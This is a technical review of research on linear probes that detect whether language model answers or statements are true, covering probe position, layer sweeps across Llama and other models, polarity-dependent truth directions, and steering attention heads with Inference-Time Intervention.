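The probes in the table score 0.72 to 0.78 at the end of the question, before the model has written any of its reply. Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to produce such scores. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Easy questions then account for three quarters of the right replies but only one eighth of the wrong ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half.

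Such a probe cannot distinguish between replies sampled for the same question. This matters less here because the model always picked the most probable token, so the question fully determined the reply. The activations could in principle already encode the coming answer, but a good probe score doesn't establish that they do.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a model's activations add to what anyone could infer from the question. They took the difference of means at the end of TriviaQA questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also trained classifiers on an unrelated OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. On new TriviaQA questions, the text classifiers did better for five of the six models, scoring 0.85 against 0.80 for the activations in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. On questions asking which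 country a city is in, however, the activations did better, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 against 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifiers.

So the end-of-question signal seems to include something about the model's own knowledge that carries over to other factual questions. It carried over poorly to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where scores were between 0.50 and 0.60. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had especially low scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction may represent confidence, which fits the results better than a judgement about a particular answer.

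The signal extends beyond trivia to code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

Later studies mostly find that reading some of the answer improves on this, though often by less than in the maths rows of the table. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) trained probes on English or Hindi questions and tested them on a mixture of the two languages. In all six comparisons across three models, probes did better at the last answer token than at the last prompt token, by 0.01 to 0.06. *DRIFT* (2026) used a detector that reads the question and the answer. On a multiple-choice exam whose answers include several steps of reasoning, its AUROC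 rose by 0.049 as the share of answer tokens it could read increased from 5% to 100%.

Orgad and colleagues have more direct evidence that the answer tokens contain information beyond the difficulty of the question. They sampled 30 replies to each question and used the probe at the last exact answer token to choose one. A probe at the end of the question could not choose between the replies. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, choosing by probe gave 71% accuracy on TriviaQA, compared with 67% for the most frequent answer and 63% for the model's ordinary reply. On Math, the figures were 70%, 57% and 55%.

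For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30. The probe picked the one correct reply, "Blaenavon". Among all TriviaQA questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe picked a right reply 53% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. In the base version of Mistral-7B, however, the method reached only 62% on TriviaQA, slightly below the model's ordinary replies.

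### Why the probes fail on other tasks

A probe that works at the answer tokens for one task often fails at the same tokens for another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine, using the token and layer that worked best for the test dataset. They scored each pair of datasets as the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe with reversed labels also counts as a success. Small margins above 0.5 are hard to interpret because no score can fall below 0.5.

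Most pairs exceeded 0.5, but the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which requires no training, usually did about as well. The probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills. Those trained on one set of factual questions worked on others, and there was some transfer among the common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

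In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found much the same failure at the special token that ends a reply, so reading the answer tokens is not the cause. They used seven datasets and three models. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions but not to biology or maths, and training on a mixture of all the other tasks didn't solve the problem. The cosine between two probes' directions was mostly below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for one pair of the factual sets. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" may be too strong for some pairs, but the directions clearly differ.

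The finding about position holds even though the probes' directions did not transfer between tasks, because each score in the table comes from a probe trained and tested on the same task. The scores therefore show where a newly trained probe will work well, whatever direction it finds, and the peak at the answer appeared in nearly all ten datasets. The failure to transfer is evidence against the broader claim that the peak marks where a model represents, in a general way, whether its answer is correct. The probes may be using different features at the same position, such as confidence in a remembered fact for trivia and something else for arithmetic. A detector for a new kind of task will probably need to be trained on labelled replies from that task.

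### Information from the question and from the answer

Luo and colleagues investigated where the information at the answer tokens comes from. In a reply to "What is the capital of South Carolina?", attention may bring in information from the words "capital" and "South Carolina", or a probe may rely on the reply alone. They zeroed the attention from all later positions to those key question words, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called an example question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 models from 2025 trained for reasoning, on four sets of factual questions.

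This sorting guarantees some difference between the groups, so Luo and colleagues added two other tests. They replaced the key question words with words from another question, which changed the probe's verdict much more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones. When they ran the models on the replies without any question, the probe's output shifted a lot for question-anchored examples and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Blocking random question words had little effect on either group. The results were similar whether the probe read the final token, the token before the answer or the last answer token.

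The question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that the probes depend on the question when the model knows the fact, and on patterns in the reply when it doesn't. Another possible explanation is that removing the question makes any answer look unsupported, which pushes the probe towards "wrong". Answers that the probe had already classified as wrong would then stay that way and be counted as answer-anchored, whether the probe had relied on the question or the answer.

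This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A second linear probe, applied to unaltered activations, predicted an example's group with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88 in Llama-3-8B. If the groups only reflected the first probe's output, which is itself a linear function of such activations, the second probe's AUROC should have been close to 1. Separating the groups also had some practical use. Training a probe for each group and weighting the two by the predicted group raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and from 0.70 to 0.75 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

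An answer can depend on the question and still be false. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often occur together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated such errors from guesses by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. In Llama-3-8B, detectors had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that depended strongly on the subject, and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. Only 16% of the errors depended strongly on the subject, so a test on all errors together would largely hide this weakness. Error detectors therefore seem to rely largely on whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

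### The first wrong token

Errors often span several tokens, and the first may be easier to detect than the rest. Snel and Oh (2025) examined this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using replies from three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The replies came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which annotators marked unsupported or contradictory passages. Snel and Oh relied on measures such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and trained no probes.

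For the first token of a marked passage, entropy separated wrong tokens from unmarked ones with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage had six to eight tokens, so this method could barely detect most of the tokens in a typical error. Results for the first token also varied widely between replies.

This is likely because the model has many options for the word where the error starts and fewer for the words that follow. If a model is asked who invented the telephone and wrongly starts the name with "Thomas", it may then give "Edison" a high probability. The low entropy at "Edison" reflects how well the word fits after "Thomas" and is little evidence of whether the answer is right.

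Orgad and colleagues' probes worked better at the last answer token than at the first, but this doesn't contradict the entropy result, because the two methods measure different things. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token and is computed from the activations at the preceding token, before the model has made its choice. A probe at the last answer token reads a vector that can contain information about the complete answer. Snel and Oh suggest that using activations might strengthen the first token's advantage, but they did not test this, and Orgad and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, at least for short answers.

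### Answer words and full stops

A peak at the answer words is compatible with the earlier results at the full stop. In a short statement the two positions are adjacent, and the patching experiments on LLaMA-2 showed strong effects at both. Orgad and colleagues found that errors could be detected about as well from the token after the answer as from the answer's last token. In a short reply, the token after the answer will often be a full stop.

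The two positions are far apart only when more text follows the answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes last-token probes because they rely on the model carrying the signal to the end of a statement, and recommends probing at the point where the statement becomes true or false. The weaker results at the end of long replies support this advice, although they concern the model's own answers rather than statements it was given to read. A full stop several sentences after "Hartford" follows other claims, so information about the capital of Connecticut is probably of little use there. Averaging a probe's scores over the whole response removes the need to locate the answer, but includes many unrelated tokens.

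## Early, middle and late layers: true and false statements in Llama 3.1

Researchers usually choose the layer for a truth probe with a layer sweep, in which they keep the token position fixed, train a separate probe at each layer and compare the probes on held-out statements. The first sweeps for statement truth covered only a few layers and were meant to find the best one. Later sweeps through the whole network have shown that probes from two layers can score equally well but respond to different things.

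### Early comparisons in OPT and LLaMA-2

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compared five layers in two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B. They started at layer 16, halfway up, because they expected the lowest layers to deal mainly with simple features of the text and the last layer with the next token. Their data were 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They trained a small neural network on the final token's activations for five topics, tested it on the sixth, and averaged the accuracy over all six choices of test topic. They also tested the OPT classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT generated.

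| Layer | OPT-6.7b, supplied sentences | LLaMA-2-7B, supplied sentences | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Last | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

On the supplied sentences, the last layer gave the worst results in both models, though only by a small margin in OPT. The best layer was at a relative depth of 0.63 in OPT and 0.5 (layer 16) in LLaMA-2. Azaria and Mitchell tested no layer earlier than 16, so the best layer in LLaMA-2 may be earlier.

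Layer 28 scored highest on the sentences OPT generated itself. Azaria and Mitchell could not explain this result, but it may be due to chance. They report that the differences are statistically significant, but their test appears to compare 14 training runs scored on the same 245 sentences. Layer 28's lead over layer 20 is about eight sentences, so a different sample could easily reverse it.

Later studies also choose the layer with the best score. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains the same kind of classifier at six layers and reports the best one for each model, while *LUMOS* (2026) keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out development set. However, the best of many scores is partly luck. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. When he randomly swapped the labels within 45 pairs of true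 and false statements, the best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.588. The real labels gave 0.938, which is far too high to be luck, but on a dataset this small a best-layer score of 0.6 could be luck alone.

Marks and Tegmark examined at which layers true and false statements separate in the same direction across different kinds of statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, they plotted activations at the full stop of plain and negated city statements along the directions of greatest variance. At layer 6 of 40, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets. These directions were roughly at right angles at layer 11 and aligned by layer 15, a relative depth of 0.375. True and false conjunctions of two statements began to separate at later layers than single statements.

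A similar change occurred with model size. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70B model they separated in a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models build more abstract features with depth and scale. Their plots are only suggestive, because a plot of the two largest sources of variation may not show a small truth signal.

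### Nine tasks and a probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues measured the same change in April 2026. Earlier researchers had usually chosen one layer before studying the truth direction, some by patching and others by a ratio that compares the distance between the average true and average false vectors with the spread inside each group. When Poulis and colleagues computed this ratio for nine tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it peaked at different layers for different tasks, so they trained probes at all 32 layers.

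| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that the city of Lima is in Peru and the city of Oslo is in Norway. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
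| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 1 of the following cities is in Italy and 2 in Japan: Rome, Osaka, Lima, Kyoto, Oslo, Cairo. |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

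The factual tasks all draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, so the harder ones require more steps without requiring rarer facts. Each factual task has between 1,594 and 2,000 statements, and each arithmetic task has 1,000. The result in a false equation is off by 1 to 10, so the model can't reject it on size alone. The probes are linear and use the model's activations at the final full stop.

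Probing at the full stop gives a sweep across layers a useful baseline. At layer 0 the probe reads only the full stop's embedding, which is the same in every sentence, so its AUROC must be exactly 0.5. When Vicidomini ended sentences at the answer word instead, the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six small models, because the probe could already detect which word it was reading.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for F0 to F3 from the early to middle layers. For the arithmetic tasks and the longer counts, F4 and F5, probe accuracy rose only in much later layers and stayed lower. Going by these scores alone, a probe at any layer from about 4 upwards could classify a simple statement about a city as true or false.

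### An AUROC near 0 on negated statements

Poulis and colleagues found, however, that the probes they had trained on F0 generalized to negated statements (F1) only from the middle layers on. In layers 4 to 10, a relative depth of 0.13 to 0.31, the AUROC on F1 was close to 0.

The early probes score near 0 on negated statements, which means that they respond to something that remains after negation but now goes with falsehood. This is probably the close association between city and country, which the word "not" leaves unchanged. If the probes had learned something that occurs only in plain statements, they would have scored about 0.5 on negated ones.

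The F0 results could not have shown this, because association and truth coincide in plain city statements. Whether the probe counts as transferring also depends on the scoring rule. Orgad and colleagues counted reversed labels as a success in their transfer tests between tasks, and by that rule the layer-4 probe would transfer perfectly to negation. But as a lie detector, it would approve the false negated statements and flag the true ones.

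The depth at which the reversal ends differs between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative facts at layer 14 of 28, where it worked best on such facts. It had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The labels were therefore still reversed halfway through this small model, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the reversal ended at about a third of the depth. The two experiments used different facts and different probes, but the advice to "use a middle layer" is evidently unsafe without testing on negated statements.

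### Two directions and a change of balance

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), had explained the failure on negation with two directions instead of one. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, also separates them, but in opposite senses for affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini computes both from simple averages:

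t_A = average of true affirmative statements − average of false affirmative statements

t_N = average of true negated statements − average of false negated statements

t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N, and t_P to t_A − t_N

Every statement then has a sign along each direction.

| Statement | Truth | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | False | − | − |
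| Paris is not in Japan | True | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | False | − | + |

The last column is positive exactly when the city and the country match. t_P does not indicate whether a sentence contains "not", although the name "polarity-dependent" may suggest that it does. For these statements, it has the same role as close association in the explanation of the LLaMA-2 results. Poulis and colleagues write that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but a probe trained on F0 probably captures whether the city and the country match. It cannot have learned to recognize negated sentences, because F0 contains none.

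A probe trained on affirmative statements points roughly along t_G + t_P, and whether it also works on negated statements depends on which of the two vectors is longer. Suppose they are perpendicular, with lengths 1 for t_G and 2 for t_P. A true affirmative statement then scores 1 + 4 = 5 and a false one −5. A true negated statement scores 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one 3, so the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the lengths are swapped, the probe does equally well on affirmative statements, with scores still at 5 and −5, but a true negated statement now scores 4 − 1 = 3 and a false one −3.

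Poulis and colleagues measured this balance across layers by computing what share of the truth-related variance (the variation in activations that goes with whether a statement is true) lies along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, it was about 0.33 for each. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's share was shrinking. By the simple calculation above, a probe trained on plain statements should stop classifying negated statements backwards near layer 12, which fits the reversal they found in layers 4 to 10.

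Layer 12 is the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed in *Truth is Universal*. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. *Truth is Universal* uses the word "universal" for the finding that the same two directions appear in several models, among them LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. A sweep through the layers of Llama 3.1 does not contradict that finding, but it does show that the proportions at one layer cannot stand for the whole network. Together, the two directions account for only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12.

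It remains open whether t_G is a single feature that the model uses. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of several features that happen to agree on the training statements, and Bürger replied that they could not rule this out. The evidence for a single feature is that t_G, learned from simple statements ending in a full stop, also works fairly well on new topics, other types of statement and statements ending in an exclamation mark.

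For F0 to F3, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from early layers point in different directions, while probes from late layers resemble each other, with a sharp change in the middle of the network. They interpret this as convergence on a more stable truth direction. The similarity may be partly due to the residual stream carrying forward what the middle layers wrote, which would make late probes agree even if no late layer did anything further with the truth value.

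### Why counting and arithmetic come later

To judge a plain statement about a city, the model has to do one retrieval and one comparison. To judge "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", it has to add, subtract and then compare, and each step needs the result of the one before. These steps need successive layers even if they are spread across tokens, because attention reads vectors from the layer below. A sum that first appears at layer 15 is available to other positions only from layer 16 on. Poulis and colleagues also cite earlier research that places a model's arithmetic in its middle and late layers, where their probes for equations begin to work.

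Counting tasks show the same delay, except for F3, which the model can solve by checking whether both cities are in the country, much as it would for a conjunction. Probes for F3 become accurate as early as those for F2, which suggests that the model uses this shortcut. The shortcut doesn't work for longer lists. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and nearly all of the drop came with the third city. Adding a fourth and fifth city made very little further difference.

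The truth direction also stops transferring at this point. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 had 0.82. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the transfer can't be failing because the model is unable to do the task, since the truth of F4 statements is partly readable at the same place. These results don't establish that. A false F4 statement can be off by several cities, so a rough impression of whether many or few of the cities are German might be enough for an AUROC of 0.82. The F4 probe could then be reading a feature that has little to do with an exact count or with the truth direction for simple facts.

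Arithmetic probes failed in a similar way. A probe trained on single operations (A1) did well on its own task, much worse on two operations (A2), and worse still on three (A3). Training on A2 did not help with A3, where the AUROC stayed below 0.65. But the A1 probe transferred well to city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 at layer 25. Because arithmetic and city statements have almost nothing in common on the surface, this is some of the better evidence for a shared truth direction in the later layers, at least for statements the model can evaluate in a step or two.

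The results for the harder statements are less clear, because Poulis and colleagues did not test whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can tell if they are true. If the model can't determine whether a three-step equation is right, no layer will contain its truth value, so a probe can't detect it. For this reason, Vicidomini recommends testing a model's behaviour before studying its geometry, and began by measuring how many facts each model could complete correctly. In 14 small models, the share was between 26% and 42% for a standard set of facts. Without such a check, a probe's weak performance on A3 could reflect a limit of linear truth directions or a limit of the model's arithmetic.

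The harder statements are also longer, so length is another possible cause, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude it. But in the list of three, the two additional cities make the statement even longer and hardly lower the score, which is evidence against length as the main factor.

### Asking for a verdict

In all the experiments so far, the model only read the statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the cue "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the colon.

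Adding the question changed the truth directions a great deal. For F0 to F2, the directions with the question were almost at right angles to those without it. For the counting and arithmetic tasks, the two sets were more alike in the last layers. Probes trained without the question often did worse on activations with it. The drop was moderate for arithmetic, sharp at certain layers for F0 and F1, and large throughout for F3 to F5. The question sometimes also delayed the layer at which truth became readable, most clearly for F3.

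Transfer between tasks improved in some cases. At layer 25, the average AUROC on city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for the A1 probe, and the A2 probe, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed poor with every form of the question. In Gemma 2 models, by contrast, transfer improved mainly from counting probes to simple city statements.

Since one set of probes read a full stop and the other a colon, the difference in punctuation might have caused the change. As a control, Poulis and colleagues replaced the final colon with a full stop, so that the prompt ended in "Answer." The new directions closely matched those from the colon, especially in the later layers, and differed from the original directions as much as the colon directions did. The choice of last token therefore makes little difference here.

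A second control kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", so that the prompt ended with the statement's own full stop. The resulting directions closely matched those from the bare statement. Asking the model to judge correctness thus changes the directions little at the end of the statement. The change appears at the cue after it, where the model is about to reply. Much of the instruction's apparent effect therefore comes from token position. This resembles the patching results on LLaMA-2, where the end of the prompt already held the coming verdict.

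Poulis and colleagues also tried prompts that ended in "Answer:" but began with a meaningless phrase or a request to read the sentence. These prompts moved the directions too, though less, and did not improve transfer. The gain therefore seems to need both the question and a position where the model prepares its answer. Probes at that position probably detect more than the next word, because directions from a prompt that asked for "TRUE or FALSE" closely resembled those from a prompt that invited a yes or no. This suggests that the directions represent the verdict independently of how the model will phrase it.

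### Relative depth in other models

Vicidomini tested the layers of 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using 250 pairs of factual statements. The best layer for plain statements ranged from 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B to 20 of 32 in an IBM Granite model, a relative depth of 0.36 to 0.63. Further training did not change the best layer in Qwen2.5-3B, which was 17 of 36 in the base, coding and instruction-tuned versions. These peaks don't show where a model separates truth from association, because all the statements were affirmative.

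In the same study, the feed-forward blocks just above the peak tend to push true statements towards the false side of the truth direction, which may explain why scores fall after the peak. When Vicidomini removed the part of the blocks' output that lies along this direction, the separation between true and false statements recovered in 17 of 18 tests. Removing a random direction changed nothing. The late decline therefore seems to come at least partly from what these blocks add to the residual stream, and not only from other information that accumulates there.

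In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) compared right and wrong answers across layers without relying on a probe. The method, forced completion, gives a model the same question twice, once with the right answer attached and once with a wrong one, and compares the two vectors at the last position of each layer. For example, "In the US, an ambulance responds to a medical emergency. Dial:" is followed by either "911" or the British number "999". Marín used 300 such questions about transport, medicine and finance, and tested four models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

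In LLaMA-2 13B, the cosine similarity between the right and wrong versions fell to a minimum of 0.49 at a relative depth of 0.35, then rose back to 0.94 by the last layer. The minimum was 0.51 at a depth of 0.31 in Mistral 7B and 0.79 at a depth of 0.42 in StableLM-2 1.6B. These depths are close to the layers where plain and negated statements align in LLaMA-2 13B and Llama 3.1.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two different answers produce different vectors even when they don't differ factually. Marín tested this with 52 neutral questions, and their cosine in LLaMA-2 13B still fell to 0.59. About four fifths of the drop from 1 to 0.49 thus occurred without any factual difference. A linear probe, a more direct test, peaked at 0.35 in LLaMA-2 13B, 0.47 in Mistral 7B and 0.21 in StableLM-2. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points from these peaks to the last layer,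 but the decline was not statistically significant for any single model.

After LLaMA-2 13B read the wrong answer, its late layers strongly favoured that answer over the right one, which Marín calls active suppression of the truth. But when the models read the right answer, they came to favour it instead. A simpler description is that late layers favour whichever answer the model has just read, which is weak evidence of how it represents truth.

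The fourth model, Qwen2 1.5B, showed no difference between right and wrong answers on any measure. Marín suggests that models may need at least about 1.6 billion parameters to process facts in this way. This is doubtful because the probe for Qwen2 had only one valid layer, which points to a technical fault, and because Vicidomini found a clear truth signal in the closely related Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters and a weaker one at 0.5 billion.

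### Model size and the single token

Poulis and colleagues repeated their experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and on the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2. In all four models, probes transferred well among F0 to F2 and poorly to the harder counting tasks. All four models are small, and none is a reasoning model trained to work through problems in writing before answering. The change that Marks and Tegmark saw between 13 and 70 billion parameters gives some reason to expect that a larger model would align its truth directions at a shallower relative depth, or for more kinds of statement, but no sweep this detailed has tested that.

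Probing only the full stop affects the late tasks most. A layer sweep there shows the layer at which information reaches that token, which may be well after the layer where the model computed it. In "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", the country comes before the list, so the model could compute whether each city is German at that city's own position. The five results would then be at separate positions in fairly low layers, and a probe at the full stop would find nothing until attention had collected and counted them. Probes at the cities' positions could show whether the model has trouble recognizing the German cities or counting them.

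## Attention heads that separate true from false answers: LLaMA-7B and a later test

A probe on the residual stream reads the summed output of every component below it, so it can't show which component supplied the truth signal. To find out, Li and colleagues (2023) probed each attention head of LLaMA-7B separately. They then shifted the outputs of the heads whose probes were most accurate to make the model's answers more truthful, a method they called Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). Together, the probing and the intervention suggested that a small set of heads represents truth. But in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that optimized edits to randomly chosen heads can work just as well.

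### One probe for each head

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in all, and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers at every token position. Li and colleagues joined each TruthfulQA question to one of its answers, ran the text through the model and saved every head's vector at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the 5,918 pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest.

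In every layer, probes on many heads did no better than chance. Chance is about 56% here, the accuracy of always answering "false", because TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question. The best head, head 18 of layer 14, reached 83.3%. Luck can't explain that result, because the best of 1,024 useless probes would probably score no more than about 60%. The more accurate heads were mostly in early to middle layers, though each layer had a few that stood out.

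Some of the accuracy may still come from features of the answers other than their truth. Li and colleagues describe a random split of the pairs, so different true answers to the same question, which often paraphrase each other, probably ended up on both sides of the split. Many true answers in TruthfulQA also deny the premise of the question, as in "Nothing in particular happens if you smash a mirror", so a head that detects denial would do fairly well on this dataset.

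A single probe trained on the outputs of all 1,024 heads together reached 84.4%, barely more than a probe on the best head, head 18, alone. The heads seem to carry much the same information, although the combined probe may also have overfit, because it had 131,072 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training pairs.

The type of probe also affects how concentrated the signal looks. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) probed the heads of LLaMA-2-7B with small neural networks. They found truth-related information in many more heads than linear probes had indicated, with the largest gains in the first six layers. A nonlinear probe can compute distinctions that a head's output contains only implicitly, so these heads may not all represent truth in a form the model can easily use.

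### Shifting the top heads

ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy on the validation set and changes only the top K. For each of these, it computes

head output(new) = head output + α · σ · θ

The vector θ has length 1 and points from the head's average output for false answers to its average output for true ones. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, so α sets the size of the shift in standard deviations. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves by 3 along θ. ITI adds the same vector at every token the model generates and does not shift the other heads. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 after trying various settings on a tenth of the questions.

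A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range, but even shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions hardly changed LLaMA-7B's score.

Because the added vector is the same for every question, it can't carry information about which answer is right. It can only change a general tendency, such as how readily the model repeats a popular belief. Before the shift, the model answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. After the shift, it answered that the pieces will break. Its answer to which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious changed from chocolate to "I have no comment".

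"I have no comment" counts as truthful, so Li and colleagues mainly report the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. They used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models to judge the answers. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 42.3% | 31.6% → 45.1% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
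| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The best-known result is Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues describe this as a gain in truthfulness, but the figures are for the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. Alpaca's answers stayed almost fully informative. Vicuna also improved, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

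The multiple-choice score (often called MC1) is the share of questions for which the model gives a true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. It rose much less than the scores for written answers. The shift evidently changes what the model writes more than how it ranks answers it is given.

The choice of heads and the choice of direction both seemed to matter. On the combined measure, LLaMA-7B reached only 35.4% when all 1,024 heads were shifted, compared with 42.3% for the selected heads. Using the probe's own direction instead of the difference of means gave 34.8%, similar to the result of steering at the full stop in LLaMA-2.

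ITI has not worked well on newer models. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *REAL* that it lowered the multiple-choice score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.6% to 36.7% and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.2% to 24.5%. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations.

The size of the effect is uncertain even on an older model. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Zhan and colleagues report that ITI raised the share of truthful answers from LLaMA-2-7B-chat from 33% to 55%. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 as the judge and found a rise from 56% to 58% for the same model. The scores without ITI already differ by 23 percentage points, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the judges and their instructions.

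### Sixteen selected heads against sixteen random ones

Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on Alpaca with 16 heads. They first used the original method and compared the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better on the combined measure (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. On its face, this is good evidence that the selected heads are special.

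However, ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the shifts. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise, and θ points in a nearly arbitrary direction. Randomly chosen heads may therefore fail because their shifts are bad, even if better shifts to the same heads would work. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit for each set of heads.

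Wang and Veitch approximated the best edit by training it. Their training data pair a truthful answer with a false answer to the same question, and for each pair they compute

margin = log(p_new(true) / p_old(true)) − log(p_new(false) / p_old(false))

Here p_old is the probability the original model assigns to an answer, and p_new is the probability after the edit. Training moves the margin towards a fixed target, with values from 1 to 5 tested. Reaching a target of 1 multiplies the odds of the truthful answer against the false one by about 2.7, and reaching a target of 5 multiplies them by about 148. Because the target is fixed, training does not keep widening the margin, which helps preserve other qualities such as informativeness. This method, IPO, is usually used to train whole models on people's preferences between answers.

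The edit itself has nearly the same form as ITI:

head output(new) = head output + (a · o) · b

The vector b replaces θ, and a · o replaces the fixed strength, where o is the list of all head outputs in that layer. Training adjusts a and b and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wang and Veitch confine the edit to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

When it wasn't restricted to particular heads, the trained edit scored nearly perfectly on truthfulness and informativeness combined, far better than ITI. Its score barely fell when it was restricted to the 16 selected heads, but often barely fell with 16 random heads either, even though the same random sets had done poorly with the original method.

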